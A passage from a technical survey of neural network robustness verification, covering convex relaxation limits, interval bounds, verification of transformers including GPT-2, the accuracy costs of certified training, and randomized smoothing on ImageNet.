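| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| for provability | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the second row, the mixed-integer solver proved robustness for at least 27% of the test images for which LP-ALL could not. LP-ALL may miss even more, since the solver was limited to one hour. Finding the best triangles improved on the fast method by only about ten percentage points. Two hidden layers were enough to produce this much error.

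In a further experiment, Salman and colleagues estimated the largest radius at which an image is safe. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the radius that relaxations could prove safe was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which PGD found a counterexample. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. This evidence is weaker than the table's because it covers only ten images per dataset, and part of the difference may be due to PGD missing closer counterexamples.

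Some verifiers use Lagrangian duality, which turns the search for a minimum into a search for the best lower bound on it. Salman and colleagues prove that these methods have the same limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier. Their theorem applies to layers in which no two outputs share an input, including ReLU and sigmoid layers.

Methods can get tighter bounds than the triangle by using more information than one neuron's range. In the example, x₁ and x₂ are each at most 1, so the neuron ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) is at most (1 + x₁)/√2 and also at most (1 + x₂)/√2. The triangle misses both limits because it uses only the sum x₁ + x₂. The other neuron satisfies the same inequalities with −x₂ in place of x₂. Adding the limit (1 + x₂)/√2 for the first neuron to (1 − x₂)/√2 for the second gives g ≤ 1. This bound is exact and requires no splits.

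*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) builds inequalities of this kind into two verifiers. On ERAN, a standard collection of networks, even its fast propagation method proved more than the strongest possible method within the barrier. However, each inequality still covers only one neuron. The inequalities do not help with the toy network f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), whose neurons have only one input. For that network, a verifier has to relate the two neurons to each other or split at zero.

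### What the impossibility theorems assume

Take three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, and a network that should be positive only at the middle one:

f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

The network f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) is positive for every x between −1.5 and 1.5. On the range from −1.4 to 1.4, its true minimum is 0.1. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound of −0.3 because it allows both ReLUs to reach 0.4 together, although they are never active at the same x. IBP can prove that the output is positive only for ranges that extend less than 1.25 either side of zero.

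In 2021 Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich proved that replacing the network does not solve this. For any network that classifies three such points, there is a true property that interval analysis cannot prove. The property can depend on the network, so the theorem does not mean that intervals are useless at a fixed radius. They also showed that for some sets of well-separated points, no network with one hidden layer can classify the points in a way that interval analysis can prove robust.

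Baader, Vechev and two colleagues later proved that for some very simple functions, such as the larger of two numbers, no ReLU network has triangle-relaxation bounds that are exact on every box of inputs. One way to compute max(x₁, x₂) is x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives this network an upper bound of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Other networks for the same function may have tighter bounds on this box, but each will have inexact bounds on some other box.

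The theorem applies only to exact bounds, not approximate ones. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already shown in 2020 that any continuous function can be approximated as closely as desired by a ReLU network for which interval analysis gives bounds as close as desired to the function's true range. Such a network could be enormous, and training is not guaranteed to find it. The theorems therefore do not rule out networks designed to suit loose bounds.

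Relaxations that cover several neurons jointly are more powerful, but Yuhao Mao, Yani Zhang and Vechev proved that they are also incomplete for general ReLU networks if each relaxation covers only a limited number of neurons and layers. They can become exact if one first adds suitable neurons to the network or divides the input set into pieces, and dividing the input is a form of branch and bound.

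### Memory

A method for computing tight bounds is usable only if it fits in the machine's memory. If CROWN stored a four-byte coefficient for every pairing of the 3,211,264 neurons in VGG-16's first layer with the network's 150,528 inputs, the coefficients would take about 1.9 terabytes, 80 times the 24 GB of the largest GPU in VNN-COMP.

Nearly all of those coefficients are zero, because a first-layer neuron depends on only 27 inputs. A verifier can store the small patch that each neuron depends on. This saves a great deal in the early layers, but the patches grow with depth:

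| Convolutional layer of VGG-16 | Neurons | Patch | Full table | Patches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3,211,264 | 3 × 3 | 1,934 GB | 0.35 GB |
| 4th | 1,605,632 | 14 × 14 | 967 GB | 3.8 GB |
| 7th | 802,816 | 40 × 40 | 483 GB | 15 GB |
| 10th | 401,408 | 92 × 92 | 242 GB | 41 GB |
| 13th | 100,352 | 196 × 196 | 60 GB | 46 GB |

(Sizes are for lower bounds only and ignore the edges of the image, where patches are smaller.)

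Some intermediate tables are larger than the final ones, because the procedure passes back through the first layer on its way to the image, and that layer has far more neurons than the image has numbers. A neuron in the 13th convolutional layer can depend on 194 × 194 positions there, with 64 filters at each, so it temporarily needs about 2.4 million coefficients, or 9.6 MB. A 24 GB card could hold the coefficients for roughly 2,500 such neurons at a time, so it would have to process the layer in at least 40 portions, which keeps memory within limits but takes longer.

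A verifier can save time and memory by running IBP first and using the backward procedure only for neurons that IBP cannot show to be stable. If only one pixel of the image may change, at most about 3% of VGG-16's ReLUs need the backward procedure. For the final property, the verifier has to bound only 999 differences between class scores, which take about 13 GB even at the first layer. If every pixel may change by a useful amount, IBP can't show far more of the neurons to be stable, and much of this saving is lost.

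Zonotopes have a similar problem. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a centre plus a list of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. A weighted layer maps this shape exactly, so the 20-layer example causes no loss of precision here either. But each unstable ReLU adds a generator for its error. If 1% of the neurons in VGG-16's first layer are unstable, that layer alone adds about 32,000 generators. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that, in practice, verifiers limit the number of generators by removing some as they go. This again makes the set larger than necessary.

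### What attention adds

ReLU networks have only one kind of nonlinearity, but transformers have several. In a transformer, each image patch or piece of text yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying a query by the keys gives scores, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) presents the first verification method for this architecture and identifies two difficulties: attention multiplies uncertain quantities together, and it makes every position depend on all the others. The method's linear bounds were much tighter than IBP's on networks that classify the sentiment of short texts.

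Products are hard to enclose with linear bounds. If x lies between −r and r, and y between −s and s, the best linear bounds on xy are off by r·s when x and y are both zero. For example, if both lie between −1 and 1, the bounds allow xy to be −1 at that point, when it is actually 0. The bounds are just as loose when x and y are always equal, even though their product can then never be negative.

In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, each attention score is a sum of 64 products, and each of the 12 blocks has 12 attention heads. The vision transformer ViT-Base has the same dimensions. Its 196 image patches form 38,416 pairs, so computing the scores takes about 354 million products of uncertain numbers, and computing the weighted averages takes about 354 million more.

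Softmax bounds also become loose when each weight is bounded separately, because this ignores the fact that the weights add up to one. Suppose two scores lie between −1 and 1 and the values they weight both equal 10. The output is always 10, but bounding each weight separately between 0.12 and 0.88 gives an output range of 2.4 to 17.6. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that interval arithmetic loses the fact that one weight rises when another falls. The paper keeps this link by expressing all weights through the same set of variables.

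*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. It proves that when the values are fixed and each score can vary independently within its own range, the average is largest or smallest with every score at one end of its range, because raising a score pulls the average towards its value. At the maximum, values above some threshold have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. With 196 patches there are 2¹⁹⁶ combinations of ends, but after sorting the values a verifier has to check only 197 thresholds. In a real network, however, the values are uncertain too, and the scores cannot vary independently because they all depend on the same image.

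Layer normalization rescales a list of numbers to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For a list of two numbers a and b with a > b, the results are always 1 and −1. The standard deviation and the distance from a to the mean are both (a − b)/2, so if a − b lies between 0.1 and 2, each lies between 0.05 and 1. A verifier that bounds them separately and then divides gets bounds of 0.05 and 20 for a value that is always 1. If the computed range of the standard deviation reaches zero, only the small constant that implementations add for stability keeps the bounds finite.

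Branch and bound helps less with products of two variables than with ReLUs. Splitting a ReLU at zero removes the error of its linear bounds completely, but no single split does this for a product. Halving the range of one variable only halves the error, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes ten rounds of halving, which produce 1,024 pieces for one variable of one product. This limit also applies to GenBaB, the component of α,β-CROWN that extends branching to functions other than ReLU.

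Better linear bounds are still possible. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed bounds with adjustable ones, much as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. The adjustable bounds verified many instances that could not be verified with earlier methods, including one considered optimal by one measure of average error, and their advantage grew with depth. The fixed bounds minimised the error at each operation, but these results show that doing so does not necessarily minimise the error at the output.

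### Attempts on GPT-2

The survey *NLP Verification* (2024) describes DeepT, a zonotope-based verifier, as handling much larger transformers than the first method could. Recent work has reached GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. The radii for text apply to the numbers that represent words inside the network, so they are not comparable with colour steps in images.

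*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds a linear approximation from the network's response to tiny changes around one input, then adds an error term that bounds everything the approximation misses. The paper tests this method on BERT-tiny, a small language model that classifies the sentiment of short texts, and on GPT-2's prediction of the next word, with 50 samples at each radius. Computing the response of all 50,257 possible GPT-2 outputs was infeasible, so the method bounds a smaller set.

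*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds the output of a single attention head along a single direction. In a network built like GPT-2, this direction can be the difference between two rows of the matrix that produces the word scores. The certificate then bounds how much the head directly adds to one word's lead over another, with the scale of the final layer normalization held fixed. According to the paper, interval bounds on attention have a first-order error, so halving the radius only halves the error, whereas a second-order error would shrink to a quarter. Nobody has established the order of the error for the linear and zonotope methods used on transformers.

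*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) also works on one layer at a time. It studies simpler networks trained to imitate parts of a language model so that people can interpret what those parts compute. A verifier bounds the largest difference between the imitation and the original over a set of similar inputs. On GPT-2, this bound grows in later layers. Looseness is not the only cause, because the differences found by attacks also grow.

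Ladner and Althoff could not propagate the set of inputs through the whole model because the enclosures often became too wide to be useful. Instead, for each layer, they ran sample sentences through the network and took the convex hull of the resulting points. The hull contains everything between the samples, but it may not contain every value that a permitted change to the sentence can produce.

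Compositional verification, the proposed way to obtain a proof for the entire model, handles one block at a time, so each block's input set must contain everything the previous block can produce. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the set used was about five times too small. To be efficient, the method also needs an axis-aligned box between consecutive blocks, so a verifier would lose information there in the same way as IBP does in the 20-layer example. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining some blocks to make their outputs easier to bound.

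## What training for provability gains and costs

Retraining parts of a network so that their outputs are easier to bound, as Ladner and Althoff suggest, is already standard practice for small image classifiers. Certified training includes computed bounds in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the network learns both to give correct answers and to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, it raises certified accuracy from about zero to 66%. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by very little for digits but by a great deal for photographs at larger radii.

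### Why other networks resist certification

For an ordinarily trained network, the robustness property is often false. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to copy another network's answers on unaltered images, without showing them any attacks. One of these classifiers labelled 81.32% of the test images correctly. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, reduced this to 0.52% by changing each colour value by up to 8/255, and no verifier can certify more than that at the same limit. With a limit of 2/255, a similar network still labelled 30.72% correctly.

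Adversarial training removes much of this weakness. In each step, PGD alters the image to mislead the current network, and training then adjusts the weights to favour the right label for that altered image. Melis and colleagues trained a network this way for 2/255. It labels 88.67% of images correctly, or 72.41% under AutoAttack. But α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds each, nor for any of the first 10 on four other adversarially trained networks. A network with a certified accuracy of 20% would fail on all ten images about one time in nine, but fifty failures across the five networks are much harder to attribute to chance.

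Bosman, Berger and colleagues met the same obstacle in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, where they searched for the largest radius at which they could prove each image robust. Adversarial training increased these radii in most cases on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but verification generally took more computation. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, complete verification took too much computation to give dependable results. One likely reason adversarial training slows verification is that an attack quickly finds a counterexample on a fragile network, while on a robust one the verifier has to settle every case. Adversarial training also trains the network to be correct only at the points the attack visits, and does not narrow the bounds that a verifier computes for the rest of the box.

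### Putting bounds into the loss

Adversarial and certified training both try to minimise the worst-case loss, averaged over the training images:

max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and L is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes, L equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's.

Suppose the correct class leads by 3 on the original image, which gives a loss of 0.05. Within the box, the lead falls as low as 0.8, so the worst-case loss is 0.37. Finding that point exactly is as hard as verification, so training has to use an estimate. PGD might stop at a lead of 1, for a loss of 0.31, which is too low. Interval bounds might guarantee only that the lead is at least −2, for a loss of 2.13, which is much too high. Adversarial training uses the PGD estimate, and certified training in its original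 form uses the one from interval bounds.

Training with IBP takes these steps:

1. Draw a box of radius ε around each image in the current batch.
2. Carry the midpoint and radius of the box through every layer with the interval formulas.
3. For each wrong class, subtract its highest possible score from the lowest possible score of the correct class. The result is a guaranteed lead, which is often negative.
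4. Compute the cross-entropy from these guaranteed leads instead of the actual ones.
5. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, and continue with the next batch.

The interval formulas are ordinary arithmetic, so the gradient shows how each weight affects the bounds. The toy network from the first section illustrates the effect. Give its two identical neurons the output weights w and −w, with w positive:

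f(x) = w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x)

The output is zero whatever w is, so w does not affect the ordinary training loss. But for x between −1 and 1, the interval bounds on f are −w and w, so IBP training shrinks w towards zero. This removes the cancellation, which interval arithmetic cannot account for. Some useful computations also depend on cancellation, and IBP training removes those too.

Starting at the full radius makes training unstable, because the bounds on an untrained network are so wide. Training therefore usually starts with the ordinary loss and then raises ε gradually from zero. During this ramp, a weight κ moves from 1 towards 0 in the combined loss

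κ·L(clean) + (1 − κ)·L(IBP)

The original method by Sven Gowal and colleagues needed hundreds of passes through the training data for the ramp, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Zhouxing Shi and colleagues later shortened the ramp with better starting weights, an extra penalty in the loss, and layers that normalise the values passing through the network.

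### Methods between attack and bound

The most accurate certified networks come from methods that mix the two estimates.

SABR runs PGD, then centres a small box near the point it finds, keeping the small box inside the full one. It applies IBP only to the small box. If this box is a tenth as wide as the full one, the radius entering the first layer is ten times smaller, and the interval errors shrink accordingly. For a CIFAR-10 image, such a box contains only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the full box's volume, so the loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case over the full box.

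TAPS splits the network in two. IBP computes a box of possible values at the split, and PGD searches that box for values that the second half misclassifies. The box is too large and the search misses some of the worst points, so the two errors partly offset each other. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L(MTL-IBP) = (1 − α)·L(PGD) + α·L(IBP)

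This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. In the two-class example, the loss is 0.49 at α = 0.1 and 0.33 at α = 0.01, and the true worst-case loss of 0.37 lies between them. Even a small α can have a strong effect, because when the lead is negative, the cross-entropy grows almost in proportion to its size. If the guaranteed lead is −1,000, the IBP term adds 10 to the loss at α = 0.01.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, keeps the IBP term and changes the other one. It trains a network on images altered by PGD to match the class probabilities that an adversarially trained network, the teacher, gives the original images. This limits how confident the new network should be. If the teacher assigns 80% to the correct class and 10% to another, the correct class's score should ideally lead the other's by log 8, or about 2.1. Ordinary labels set no such limit, because the cross-entropy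 keeps falling as the lead grows. A rival method, CC-DIST, copies the teacher's internal features as well as its resistance to attack.

A low value of any of these mixed losses does not prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

### The price in accuracy

The networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition are a good measure of the state of the art. The table compares them with the adversarially trained networks of Melis and colleagues and, for each test, one other leading certified result. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack for the adversarially trained networks and certified accuracy for the rest.

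| Test | Adversarial training | Competition network | Another leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% / 72.41% | 83.54% / 66.04% | 79.21% / 65.08% (AD-CERT) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% / 41.99% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 54.84% / 40.39% (SortNet) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% / 33.16% | 41.21% / 27.81% | 39.75% / 30.67% (MTL-IBP) |

All of these are seven-layer convolutional networks except SortNet, whose architecture limits how much each layer can stretch distances. The MTL-IBP result in the last column comes from Kaulen and colleagues. AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues present as the best method for ReLU networks, no longer holds every record. The competition network beats it on both measures at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT certifies 28.19% of images, and the MTL-IBP network certifies about 2.5 percentage points more at almost the same accuracy.

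Ordinary classifiers label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They are usually much larger than these seven-layer networks, so certification explains only part of the difference in accuracy. Still, an engineer who needs a guarantee at 8/255 has to accept a network that mislabels 43% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On TinyImageNet, the competition network mislabels 59% of images, even though its guarantee covers changes of only one colour step.

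On MNIST, by contrast, certified training lowers standard accuracy only slightly. For changes of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), AD-CERT's network has a standard accuracy of 99.25% and a certified accuracy of 98.53%, while its teacher has a standard accuracy of 99.47%. At a radius of 0.3, the network has a standard accuracy of 98.85% and a certified accuracy of 93.98%, while its teacher has a standard accuracy of 99.43%. Under AutoAttack at that radius, the certified network is more accurate than its teacher, at 94.64% compared with 93.83%. Verification papers rely most on MNIST, where certified training looks best, so a reader who knows the method only from MNIST would badly underestimate how much accuracy it loses on photographs.

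Certified training lowers accuracy but produces a network whose robustness is almost fully known. For AD-CERT at 8/255, AutoAttack leaves 36.69% of the images correctly labelled and the verifier certifies 35.84%, a gap of less than one percentage point. The gap is 3.3 points at 2/255 and just under 3 on TinyImageNet. For adversarially trained networks, it is nearly as large as the accuracy under attack. Certified training thus shifts most of the difficulty from proving robustness to training an accurate network.

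### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds usually does not produce better networks, even though loose bounds reduce accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović and colleagues first compared relaxations on one fixed, ordinarily trained MNIST network, where the tighter ones certified more images. They then trained the same architecture separately with each relaxation. IBP, the loosest, often produced networks that were more certifiable than those trained with the tighter CROWN and DeepZ.

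Their explanation is that tight relaxations make the loss hard to minimise. The loss can jump, bend sharply, and react so strongly to changes in the weights that gradient descent gets stuck. A single neuron whose input ranges from −1 to u can show a jump. By its smallest-area rule, CROWN chooses the lower line y = 0 if u is below 1 and y = z if u is above 1. The lower bound on the neuron's output is therefore 0 at u = 0.99 and −1 at u = 1.01, whereas the interval bound stays at 0. A tiny change in a weight can move u across this threshold, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump.

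If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should make tight relaxations usable, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) pursues this idea. Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at one setting of the weights with its average over random nearby settings. In the example, averaging over Gaussian noise in u with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the jump into a slope. The average bound is about −0.16 at u = 0.9, −0.5 at u = 1 and −0.84 at u = 1.1, so gradient descent can now move u in the better direction.

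Another explanation is that training changes how tight the bounds are. Melis and colleagues report that Yuhao Mao and colleagues found that IBP training produces networks on which interval bounds are relatively tight, while training with other relaxations does not. So how loose a relaxation is on an ordinary network is a poor guide to how loose it will be on a network trained with it. Both explanations can be true, because a loss that is easy to optimise lets the optimiser reach networks that suit interval bounds, and a tighter method can still do the final proof.

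The mixed methods succeed, and *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* points out that they deliberately make the interval bounds unsound to constrain the network less. So precision does help, provided that it doesn't make the loss hard to optimize.

### How much comes from tuning

Results for certified training methods are usually reported to two decimal places, but comparisons between the methods are less reliable than that precision implies. Each method has many settings, such as α, the length of the ramp and the strength of the attack, and researchers have often tuned them by hand. CTBench, a library and benchmark by Mao, Stefan Balauca and Martin Vechev, evaluated the methods on a common basis and searched up to 250 combinations of settings. Kaulen and colleagues objected that CTBench still tuned each method towards a single compromise between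 accuracy and provability, often one that favoured provability.

They looked instead for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one measure without losing on the other. For each method and test, they ran 300 training trials, using an optimiser that chose the next settings based on earlier results. To save time, they used only fast bounds to estimate certified accuracy during the search, then ran α,β-CROWN on selected networks. The table shows standard and certified accuracy for some of the methods, as reported in earlier papers, CTBench and the new search.

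| Test | Method | Earlier paper | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85% / 20.46% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56% / 26.09% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

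(CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.)

In CTBench, MTL-IBP certifies almost seven percentage points more TinyImageNet images than SABR before the new hyperparameter search. After the search, the gap is less than two points, and SABR has the higher standard accuracy. Much of the apparent progress from one method to the next therefore came from better tuning. Some of the gains for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from restoring the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one, a step that later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

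In a controlled comparison by Melis and colleagues, which used the same teacher and settings for both methods, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and CC-DIST certified 59.80%. CC-DIST's inventor reports 64.60% for the method. The settings had been chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher could narrow the gap.

Researchers in this field commonly tune settings on the test images, which makes the final scores look better than performance on new images would be. When Kaulen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images for tuning instead, the results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. If the networks also had fewer images to learn from, that could explain part of the drop. For comparability,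 their own main results were also tuned on the test images, so the right-hand column of the table is probably somewhat inflated too.

### Width, depth and scale

Widening a network helps certified training up to a point. Mao and colleagues found that a wide seven-layer network was the best shape for it. Kaulen and colleagues compared that network with others of five, seven and nine layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and it did very well. But the standard seven-layer network made up more than half of SABR's Pareto front, and a five-layer network appeared on the fronts for both MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues stopped each proof after 300 seconds, which may have favoured small networks.

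Time limits on verification can hide the benefit of width. Of Kaulen's two competition networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wider one has lower certified accuracy, but so many of its proofs timed out that it may still be more robust. Extra depth is a problem because interval errors grow from layer to layer. Depth makes production perception models more accurate, so they could lose the most accuracy from a training method that works best with about seven layers.

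More training data might also help, but these comparisons do not test it. Melis and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues both use only each dataset's own images. Neither group trains on ImageNet at any resolution, and their largest images are those of TinyImageNet, at 64 × 64 pixels. Going further would take considerable compute. Interval bounds need little, but each step of PGD requires a forward and a backward pass to obtain gradients. A company that can barely afford to train its detector once will not run 300 trials to find good settings.

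### Proofs that still run out of time

Even networks trained for provability can be slow to verify. Of Kaulen's 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. He drew a competition benchmark from those checks, called Challenging Certified Training. For each network, Ladner and colleagues list two instances that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Timeouts therefore make up 18 of the 60 instances, or 30%, compared with 5% of all the checks. In the competition, α,β-CROWN had an average of six minutes per instance, compared with up to 1,000 seconds for those it had settled before. It won with 38 instances solved, or 63.3%, comprising 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. Because the benchmark is deliberately hard, the 63.3% is not the chance of certifying a typical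 image.

The timeouts are linked to the loss of accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT networks on TinyImageNet with eight weights for the IBP term, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight fell, accuracy rose, both on unaltered images and under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. The networks still resisted attacks, but the verifier could prove this for fewer of the images. A faster verifier should produce more proofs and move the peak in certified accuracy towards smaller weights, where networks are more accurate.

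Longer time limits are a poor substitute for training networks that are easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1,585 hours on those trained with SABR. A 100-second limit cut these totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing the Pareto fronts. On TinyImageNet, 250 seconds were enough. Kaulen and colleagues recommend designing training methods for fast verification instead of using ever longer limits to certify a few more images. This is sensible advice for comparing methods, but a company might be happy to pay for longer runs on a deployed system, since it would verify the final network far less often than a researcher verifies candidates.

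### Whether the loss can be avoided

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable in any robust network. Suppose a faint texture of strength 5/255 identifies an object 99% of the time, while its coarse shape identifies it only 80% of the time. At a radius of 2/255, at least 3/255 of the texture survives any permitted change, so a network can rely on it. At 8/255, an attacker can erase or reverse the texture. A network that must withstand every permitted change then has to rely on the shape, which limits it to 80% accuracy. No training method or verifier could recover the difference. CIFAR-10 is probably not like this at 8/255, though, because changes of that size barely affect people's ability to recognise the pictures.

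The best empirical argument for a hard limit is that certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved. Plain IBP reached 34.97% in 2021. After five years of new methods, AD-CERT reaches 35.84%, and carefully tuned plain IBP reaches 35.35%. Kaulen and colleagues find that all the methods they tested perform about equally at this radius. They see a similar ceiling on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, though certified accuracy there is already about 94%.

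SortNet certifies 40.39% of images at 8/255, with better standard accuracy than AD-CERT. The ceiling near 36% is therefore a limit of ReLU networks trained with interval bounds, and perhaps of the seven-layer architecture, but not of the dataset. The adversarially trained network of the same shape is 16 percentage points more accurate than the competition network on unaltered images, and its accuracy under attack, 41.99%, is higher than the competition network's certified accuracy. Stronger attacks might lower that 41.99%, but unless they lower it a great deal, most of the 16-point gap comes from making robustness provable with present tools, beyond any accuracy lost to robustness itself.

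The case against a fundamental limit is even stronger at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, standard accuracy rose from 66.84% with Shi and colleagues' 2021 IBP network to 83.54% with the 2026 competition network, and certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 66.04%. Both could not have risen this much under a strict trade-off, even if test-set tuning accounts for some of the gain. Theory does not require a large loss of accuracy either, because ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist in principle, though training may not find them. The loss at 2/255 therefore comes mostly from present methods. At 8/255, these methods clearly cause some of the loss, but the evidence does not yet separate their share from the loss that robustness itself requires.

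## Certificates that reach ImageNet, and what they guarantee

Researchers have certified classifiers on full-size ImageNet photographs since 2019, three years before VGG-16 entered VNN-COMP. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer with a vote over noisy copies of the image. Lipschitz-constrained networks are built so that two outputs are never farther apart than their inputs. Conformal methods leave the network as it is and bound its behaviour on randomly drawn inputs. None of these methods requires splitting cases or tracking bounds through every neuron, and they have certified networks with up to two billion parameters. But the certified perturbations are tiny when spread over a whole photograph, and the conformal guarantee does not cover every input.

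### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new classifier g from it. To label an image x, g adds random noise to every pixel value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. In the ideal version, with infinitely many copies,

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each value. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues used this idea for the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then worked out exactly how much robustness the vote provides. If f returns the leading class with probability at least p and any other class with probability at most q, then g gives the same label to every image within the ℓ2 distance

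R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.977 becomes 2. In practice q is set to 1 − p, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Changing an image by δ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by δ, so when δ is small, the old and new distributions overlap heavily. The proof uses this overlap to limit how many votes the leading class can lose. Cohen and colleagues found that the classifier that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the leading class's share of the votes falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, a shift of 0.25 lowers the share to 0.61 at worst, and the class keeps its majority until the shift reaches 0.32.

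The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can have any size or architecture, and certification only requires running it many times. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the procedure estimates it. It first runs f on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the leading class, then on 100,000 new copies to count how often f returns that class. If f returns it for 99,000 of them, a standard confidence bound, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, puts p at 0.989 or more. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so at σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.57.

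The number of copies limits the certified radius, even when the vote is unanimous. If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image to classify 100,000 copies with a ResNet-50 on one graphics card. At that rate, 24 million copies would take over seven hours.

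They certified 500 ImageNet test images this way. The table's last column shows how much each pixel value may change if all of them change by the same amount.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% (probably 44%) | 1.31/255 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.97/255 |

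(For radius 2.0 the paper lists σ = 0.5, but with 100,000 copies no certificate at that noise level can exceed 1.91. The figure is probably a misprint for σ = 1.0, where accuracy is 44%.)

Each percentage comes from only 500 images, so it could be off by about four points. Still, random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, and no other certified method worked on full-resolution ImageNet at the time.

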